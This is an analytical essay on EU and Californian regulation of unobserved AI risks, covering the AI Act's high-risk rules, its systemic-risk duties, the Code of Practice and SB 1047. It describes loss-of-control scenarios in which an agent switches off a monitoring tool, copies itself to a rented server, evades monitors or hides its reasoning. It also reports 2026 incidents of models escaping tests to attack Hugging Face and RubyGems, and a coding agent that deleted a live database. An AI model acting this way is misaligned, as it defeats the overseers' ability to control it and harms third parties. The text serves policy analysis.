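Removing a use from the Act's list of high-risk uses is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. If the evidence is inconclusive, the use stays on the list. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants lighter rules, even though legislators, not scientists, chose the first uses on the list.

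The Commission's power to add uses by delegated act also has a large gap. A coding agent like the one that deleted a live database in 2025 falls outside the eight areas when a software company uses it for ordinary programming. The Commission could not add that use no matter how many incidents were documented, and the EU would need to pass new legislation to cover it. Separate duties on the models behind such agents cover part of the gap.

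### Managing foreseeable risks under Article 9

The provider of a high-risk AI system must run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. Article 9, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, sets out the steps. The provider first identifies the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. After launch, it adds any risks found in data from actual use. Finally, it takes measures against the risks it has found and repeats the process regularly.

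The Act is precautionary mainly because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms. As in negligence law, these can include harms that have never happened before. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider can't avoid its duties by writing "do not rely on this score alone" in the manual if it knows that busy staff will do exactly that.

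The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. For example, a provider should not build a hiring tool that copies an employer's prejudices, but it does not have to rid the employer of them.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

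Article 9 does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk or say who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, because most companies with Annex III systems check their own compliance. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. A public authority may challenge the company's decision later, whereas the Commission's 2000 guidance left such judgments to politicians from the start. Technical standards are supposed to limit the company's discretion, which is one reason their absence became such a problem.

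Article 9 mainly regulates process, meaning how a company works and what it records. Its residual-risk test also sets a substantive limit, because a provider that follows every step and still finds an unacceptable risk may not sell the system.

### A CV-screening tool with no complaints

Suppose a company has sold a CV-screening tool in the United States for three years without receiving a complaint. The tool gives employers a ranked shortlist of applicants. The company wants to launch it in the EU in January 2028.

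Annex III lists systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", so a tool that ranks applicants for interview is high-risk. It cannot use the exemption from high-risk status, because it materially influences who gets an interview and because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of systems it considers high-risk and systems it does not.

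| Recruitment tool | Classification | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants and labels them "high fit" or "low fit" | High-risk | Recruiters use the scores as a primary input, and the tool could rank women or disabled people lower |
| Searches websites and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk | The tool filters candidates and so affects who is selected |
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | The task is limited and has no material effect on selection |
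| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | The tool only confirms a fact |
| Helps a candidate adapt their own CV to a job | Not a listed use | The candidate controls the tool, outside the selection process |

Most of the company's duties fall before the launch. Besides managing risk under Article 9, it must check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity, run a quality management system, assess its own compliance and register the tool. After the launch, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Employers must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that the tool is in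 use.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The company might prepare 5,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and decide that the shortlisting rates may differ by no more than one percentage point. If the tool then shortlists 31% of the men and 27% of the women, the company has found a risk that no customer has reported. It must first try to fix the design, perhaps by removing names or retraining the model. Warning employers would not be enough if a better design were feasible. However, the company chooses the one-point limit itself, and a less careful company might choose five.

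The provider should also consider how its hiring tool might be misused. Recruiters may read only the ten highest-ranked applications and reject the rest unread. An employer may use a tool built for office jobs to hire nurses, or to decide whom to dismiss.

The clean record does not remove any of these duties. The Act classifies the tool by its purpose, and the provider has to comply before the first sale in the EU, when no European record can exist. The record is also weak evidence that the tool is fair. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software ranked them, let alone how it ranked other people, so they have little basis for a complaint. Amazon found the bias in its own recruiting tool by examining it. Three years of measured shortlisting rates would be far better evidence than three years without complaints, and the company could use them to show that its residual risk is acceptable.

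The company could also avoid these duties by launching earlier. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the rules, lets a provider keep selling a type of high-risk system without new obligations if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules began to apply and the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules even if it draws many complaints, while a tool launched in January 2028 must meet all of them even if it draws none. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to both. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it does not depend on how dangerous those products are. It will matter less for AI than it would for lifts because providers change their software often, though they may argue about which changes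 are significant.

### Is the Act really based on risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. An industry association released the study, and companies have an interest in lighter rules, but readers can check his main objections against the Act's text.

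One objection to the Act is that it contains no proper analysis of risks against benefits. This is largely correct for individual systems. The Act's definition of risk covers harm but not benefits, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk classification by showing that its hiring tool discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces. Article 7 does require the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but a company cannot take them into account when it applies the list. The usual defence is that a beneficial tool classified as high-risk can stay on the market if its provider meets the Act's requirements, and that a cost-benefit test for every product would itself be expensive. This defence is weaker when a small company drops a useful product because it cannot afford to comply.

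Ebers also thinks the Act rests on too little empirical evidence. Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jerome De Cooman (2023) reach a similar view in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, which examines the public consultations behind the Act. They argue that empirical knowledge played a small part in how the EU defined AI risk, compared with concern for rights. The consultation on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI drew 1,215 responses from companies, citizens, universities, campaign groups and public authorities. About nine in ten respondents considered possible breaches of fundamental rights an important concern. This figure helps show what worries people, but the respondents were self-selected, and their answers cannot establish how often AI breaches rights or which uses are worst.

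The legal scholar Amodio compares the Act with environmental law, where a regulator that limits a pollutant can usually measure it in air or water and compare the result with what is known about exposure. Annex III has no equivalent measurements, and the company that wants to sell the product carries out most of the later assessment. But environmental regulators have often waited decades for their measurements, and a hiring tool can reach thousands of employers within a year or two.

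One can reply, drawing on Vargas and De Gregorio, that the Act protects rights, and that nobody measures the violation of a right like a toxic dose. A chemical may be harmless below a certain concentration, but a woman whom software rejects because of her sex is wronged even if this happens to only one applicant in ten thousand. The Act's text supports this reading, because it lists fundamental rights beside health and safety and treats a breach of the laws protecting those rights as a serious incident.

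The reply explains why the EU could not rank AI uses on a single numerical scale, but it does not excuse a lack of evidence altogether. Researchers can count how often a tool rejects equally qualified women, even though they have no unit for the gravity of discrimination, and the Act requires probabilistic thresholds in testing. The reply is much stronger for hiring and policing than for water supply, where a faulty system causes injuries and outages that engineers can count. Proportionality would also mean very little if mentioning a right were enough to justify any duty.

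Biased hiring software was a documented problem with a known mechanism before the Act, so the criticism that the evidence is weak goes too far, at least for hiring tools. It remains uncertain whether a particular product is biased, and requiring the provider to check before launch is a fairly modest form of precaution. The evidence for some other uses listed in Annex III may be weaker, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones because the annex doesn't give a risk estimate for each use.

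Ebers's objection to fixed categories is the hardest to answer. A closed list includes safe products with a listed purpose and omits dangerous products without one. Defenders can cite the exemption, the Commission's power to amend the list and the certainty that a list gives companies. But the exemption does not depend on a product's actual safety record, and the Commission can amend the list only within the eight areas. Ebers thinks the EU can fix many of the Act's defects through guidelines, standards and amendments, so his criticism is mostly an argument for implementing the Act differently.

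### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and the amended text is dated 27 July, six days before the deadline. The omnibus postponed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products under Article 6(1) by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

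The omnibus explains the delay in its recitals, the paragraphs before the articles. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that were to enforce the rules. The legislators wrote that without them the duties could not take effect properly, and compliance might cost so much more that keeping the old date was not justified. The missing standards were thus the immediate cause of the delay, mainly because of what compliance might cost without them. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, each company has to decide for itself what residual risk is acceptable, and may have to start again when the standard is published.

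The legislators cited no new evidence that high-risk systems were safer than expected when they delayed the duties, and the recitals state that the changes are not meant to reduce protection. But for sixteen months people will lack whatever protection the duties would have given them, and for products launched in the meantime the gap may last much longer. The recitals describe the drawbacks of acting but do not estimate the harm that waiting could cause, although the Commission's 2000 guidance calls for examining both. However, the duties might have achieved little in those months without standards or enforcers.

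EU bodies were partly responsible for the problem. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for Annex III systems. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead. This gives companies more certainty and means that slow work on standards cannot by itself delay the duties again, but the duties could begin without standards in place.

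The omnibus changed the timetable of the high-risk rules more than their substance. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption still have to register their systems, but they have to submit less information.

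The same law tightened the rules where harm was already visible, adding a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The recitals cite the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. The ban is also partly precautionary, because it covers systems whose providers never intended such images if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate.

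A smaller change in the omnibus could produce some of the evidence that critics find lacking. To test whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The omnibus extends this permission to employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The new article explicitly creates no duty for these groups to look for bias.

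## How does the EU regulate model risks that cannot yet be measured?

The high-risk rules in the EU AI Act depend on a product's purpose, which is hard to define for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and break into computer networks. The Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, on which other companies build their products, and stricter duties for the most capable of them. The stricter duties have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules left them in place. These duties cover harms such as humans losing control of a model, whose probability nobody can calculate. Developers have to measure what a model can do and decide in advance which results would stop them from releasing it.

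### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale, from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. The Act's general definition of risk still applies, so probability matters in principle, but no one is required to quantify it.

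Testing every new model for high-impact capabilities would take a regulator a long time, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a company knows that amount before the model is ready to test.

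A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

### What providers must do and what the Commission can order

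Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft. These duties apply as soon as a model falls into the category, even if no authority has found a particular danger.

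The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It can also fine a company that gives a misleading answer to a request for information.

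Under Article 93, the Commission may order a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. This standard is close to the "solid and convincing evidence" that the court required in *Artegodan*. A laboratory test in which a model repeatedly disabled its monitoring software could probably meet it, but speculation about the goals future models might have could not.

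The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The wording is looser for these harsher measures, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would challenge a recall in court, and the judges would apply proportionality and the *Pfizer* rule against acting on hypothetical risks. Cornelißen notes that before any order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

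### The precautionary recital in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns the very general instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" into ten commitments. It is one of three chapters of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

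In a recital titled "Precautionary Principle", the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has signatories recognise the principle's important role, particularly for systemic risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". They therefore accept that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and in research and development when they identify risks. If 50 million people use a company's model and the number doubles every six months, the company should consider what could go wrong with 200 million users a year later, and with a successor that can work unsupervised for much longer.

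This is a mild use of the principle, since the recital gives companies guidance on where to look for risks but does not ban anything or reverse the burden of proof. The commitments that follow are considerably more demanding.

### How a provider would assess loss of control

Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A provider cannot leave out loss of control because it has never happened on a large scale. The drafters decided in advance that every signatory must examine it, much as legislators chose the uses in Annex III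 in advance. For other risks, such as harm to democratic processes, the provider works through a list of possible sources of risk and then decides whether its model poses them.

The provider then writes scenarios. In one, an engineer might ask an AI agent to speed up a company's software tests. The agent finds that a monitoring tool is slowing them down, switches it off, and copies itself to a rented server so it can finish the job after the engineer shuts it down. To judge how plausible this is, the provider would consider the model's capabilities (such as evading oversight and replicating itself), its tendencies (such as resisting changes to its goals), and the tools and permissions it will have.

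To analyse a risk, the provider collects outside evidence, including incident records, expert interviews and forecasts of computing power. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and some of the tests must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be in words, so a company may describe loss of control as "unlikely" with "high" impact. This allows the assessment to go ahead when nobody can put a number on the risk, but one company may use "unlikely" to mean one in a hundred and another to mean one in a hundred thousand.

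#### Risk tiers, forecasts and safety margins

The provider must also sort each of the four risks into tiers. These must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. No one can measure the probability that a model will escape human control, but testers can measure how often it gets past a monitoring tool. The Code leaves the tiers themselves to the company. For loss of control they might look like this, with invented thresholds:

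| Tier | Test result | Safeguards the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gets past monitoring tools in fewer than 10% of test tasks in which testers instruct it to try | Activity logs and ordinary access controls |
| 2 | It succeeds in at least 50% of them | Human approval for any action outside its test environment, and a second, independent monitor |
| 3 | It also copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there | No internet access, and no release until the safeguards withstand attacks by outside experts |

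A model that scores 30% falls between the first two tiers, and the company would have to explain in its framework, the document that contains these rules, how it treats such a result. The company must also estimate in the framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, a company whose best model is in tier 1 might forecast a 60% chance of reaching tier 2 within nine months. This is the clearest practical effect of the recital's idea of extrapolating trends, because even if the forecast is wrong by several months, the company has had to think about tier 2 safeguards before it needs them.

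The provider must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people or the model might get around. The provider chooses the size of the margin, so with a threshold of 50%, it might apply the tier 2 safeguards from 35%. This requirement is a version of the margin-of-safety principle in Stewart's list.

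If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A signatory also commits to stop developing the model or using it internally if the risk is unacceptable, so the rule covers more than sales.

CSET considers it critical that companies set their criteria beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near. Setting criteria early only partly prevents this, because a company may still update its framework, as long as it records what it changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could therefore move a threshold shortly before a launch, but it would have to explain the change to a regulator that can fine it.

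#### Before and after release

The provider must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For loss of control, one condition might be that a new version of the model can hide its reasoning from monitoring. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

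The provider does not need the AI Office's approval of the report and does not have to wait for an answer, so the system is less strict than medicines law. The public sees less than the regulator does, because companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this restriction because it limits outside scrutiny.

Providers keep assessing a model for as long as it is available. They choose when to run quick tests. METR's hypothetical developer runs them every time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later stage of training and before the model gets new tools. For its most capable models, a provider must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. It must also update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think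 that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss with a similar model. Under the Code, companies thus do most of the reviewing that the European Commission's 2000 guidance assigned to authorities.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health or property. The five-day deadline applies when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

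### Who signed the Code

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. By August 2025 these included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta and other companies that refused to sign the Code still have all the duties in Article 55, and must show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. CSET calls this advantage a "presumption of conformity", but it is less definite than the formal presumption, which the Act reserves for official technical standards that do not exist yet for these models.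 Since the Code is the most detailed account of what Article 55 means, it will probably influence what the Commission expects from companies that did not sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. By then, a limited form of loss of control had occurred. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

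The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Cornelißen notes that most of them had not yet been in informal contact with the office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In September, after researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

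A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, though it had filed one on a separate incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a developer might not have to report an escape that damages nothing. This is a weakness in a precautionary system, because near misses are some of the best evidence about harms that have not happened yet.

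In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further round of questions in November, when the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

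A formal case would have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Its guidelines, which METR quotes, also define a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large training run. That argument seems reasonable for a model later sold in the EU, since its developer should have considered the risk of escape while testing it. It is much weaker for an experimental model that never goes on sale. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules will miss many early cases of loss of control, because developers usually have stronger models in their laboratories than on the market.

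The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

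### Risks that nobody can list

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, raised a more basic objection before the Code existed. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that Europe took its risk management from product safety, where a manufacturer can list what might go wrong and work through the list. In AEI's view, this suited older AI systems, which sort data for a defined purpose, but not large language models, because people use them for almost anything and nobody can list the outcomes. AEI favors regulating specific applications case by case.

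The objection is correct about outcomes that nobody has thought of, because no company can set a tier for an ability it has not imagined. But the Code also requires open-ended tests, monitoring after release and incident reports, which can reveal harms that nobody listed. In addition, the tiers concern abilities, and the same ability can lead to many harms, so a company can measure how well its model evades monitoring without knowing whether the model would then delete a database or attack a hospital.

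Regulating applications would not have helped with the incidents of 2026 either, because the models were still being tested and had no application yet. AEI's approach works better for harms that depend on the setting, such as bad medical advice, where a health regulator knows far more than the AI Office. The EU uses both methods, so the disagreement is about whether the additional duties on models are worth the burden.

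### Speculative risks and documented harms

In its comments on the Code's first draft of November 2024, Hugging Face objected that speculative risks would crowd out those with better evidence. Later changes gave the company more reason to complain. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks. The final version keeps loss of control on the compulsory list, but discrimination is now only one of many examples that providers draw on when looking for further risks.

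Defenders of the Code can reply that the EU deals with discrimination through equality law, data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules. But because of the omnibus, the Act's duties on loss of control are in force and its main duties on biased hiring software are not, which is an unplanned result close to the one Hugging Face feared.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. Hugging Face itself became the victim of AI agents that had escaped from a test, so one form of loss of control has now occurred outside the laboratory, although a large-scale catastrophe is still uncertain. Whether attention to that risk takes resources from other work depends mostly on staffing. A company can hire separate teams for cyberattacks and discrimination, but an office with 36 evaluators has to choose which risks to prioritize.

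### A threshold that may catch too many models

In their statement on the Code, the chairs of the drafting group write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, but its threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed. As computing becomes cheaper, more and more ordinary models will exceed it, and the chairs cite estimates of hundreds within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computation, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption that a model poses systemic risk.

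This argument is strong as a reading of the Act but weaker as a claim about danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model comes out. However, one more such model may add little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable one. The Code partly reflects this. It exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available, and it reduces some duties for models that are as safe as one already assessed. A company with a middling model would still have to do a good deal of paperwork to show that it qualifies.

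### How much testing is proportionate?

Even for the most advanced models, someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science*, that EU law already contains a test for this but that regulators have no established method for applying it to AI. Under this test, a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

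An evaluation is suitable if it is at least minimally effective for a legitimate aim. If a model detects that it is in a loss-of-control test and behaves well for that reason, the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a regulator would struggle to justify requiring the test. An evaluation is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. If 200 automated tasks give the same information as a month with outside experts, the regulator should accept them. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

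Balance is the hardest condition to apply to loss of control, because the benefit of a test depends partly on how likely the harm is, which nobody knows. A regulator could instead consider whether any plausible result would change what the company does. A €2 million test that might keep a model off the internet is easier to defend than a €50,000 test whose result would make no difference. Mougán and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion where the answer requires a complex, evidence-based assessment that a court could not do better in hindsight. This resembles the judges' restraint in *Pfizer*, but the Commission would still have to show that it had made such an assessment.

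## How have US lawmakers treated AI risks that had not been observed?

The United States has no federal statute like the EU AI Act. Its main decisions about unobserved AI risks have come from state legislatures and, since June 2026, from the White House and the Commerce Department. California debated the question most openly. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it and asked for better evidence. A year later he signed a law that mostly requires companies to publish and report. The federal government had opposed rules of this kind, but in 2026 it held back the newest models of two companies without publishing the standard it applied.

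### SB 1047 and models that did not exist yet

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The figures were lower for companies that retrained such a model. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations as the Californian threshold. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The phrase never appeared in the bill, but it was a fair description. The bill's supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that current models lacked the dangerous abilities but models trained in the next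 couple of years might have them, so developers should start taking narrow precautions.

The bill covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. The bill therefore concerned marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

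Many of the duties began before training. A company planning a $150 million training run would first have had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. After training, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model or put it to ordinary use internally.

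This last rule was a substantive limit, but it was milder than the prohibition version in Stewart's list because a developer would not have had to show that its model posed no appreciable risk. The June version of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The final bill required "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. If the evidence was inconclusive, the state's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable or the company careless. The committee was right that the bill created no licensing system, because no official had to approve a model before its release.

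### The objection that there was little evidence

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked Wiener to put the bill aside. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. Eight days later she and seven other Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

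No known model was large enough for the bill to cover, so the lack of recorded harm could not settle whether the bill was needed. Evidence about smaller models was relevant only if larger ones would behave similarly, which was the point in dispute. But Lofgren also wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", which was a more serious problem for the bill. No standard test could reliably show whether a model might cause a critical harm, so a developer could have spent millions on testing without knowing whether a court would accept the results.

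The bill partly dealt with this by requiring courts to consider how a company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that did what its careful competitors did would have had a decent defence. This defence would have been weaker for the first company to develop a new ability, because it would have had no competitors to copy.

Lofgren also feared that a duty to build "kill switches" would scare off businesses that build on other companies' models, and that liability for later misuse would make developers stop publishing model weights. The final bill only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled, so a start-up that had downloaded a model could have kept using it. The concern about liability had more substance, because a developer that published its weights would have remained responsible for many modified versions even though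 it could no longer control how people used them.

### What the governor's veto asked for

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that developers must adopt safety protocols, though people often remember the veto as a demand for proof of harm. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

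He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model and applied strict standards to large models even when they did something trivial. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

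This request was compatible with precaution, because a trajectory is a forecast. It would be enough to show that models' scores on a test of biological knowledge had risen steadily for two years and would soon reach a dangerous level, even if nobody had ever misused a model. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are asked to extrapolate in a similar way. But Newsom did not say how strong the trend had to be or which duties it would justify. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month, which addressed "specific, known risks."

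In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point about the inconsistency. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, that supports a broader law or a better trigger rather than no law.

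### The working group's answer on evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Their final report, published in June 2025, responded to the question about evidence he had raised in the veto but did not endorse any particular bill.

The working group argued that evidence-based policy does not have to wait for observed harm. It also counted theory, simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and adversarial tests as evidence. For example, it said people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The comparison supports the general principle better than it supports any specific claim about AI. Physicists can calculate the effect of a bomb of a given size, but no one has a similar theory for predicting what a model trained with ten times more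 computing power will do.

The group also sorted AI risks by the evidence for them. It treated scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and loss of privacy as established harms. It called the evidence unclear but growing for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. It advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk.

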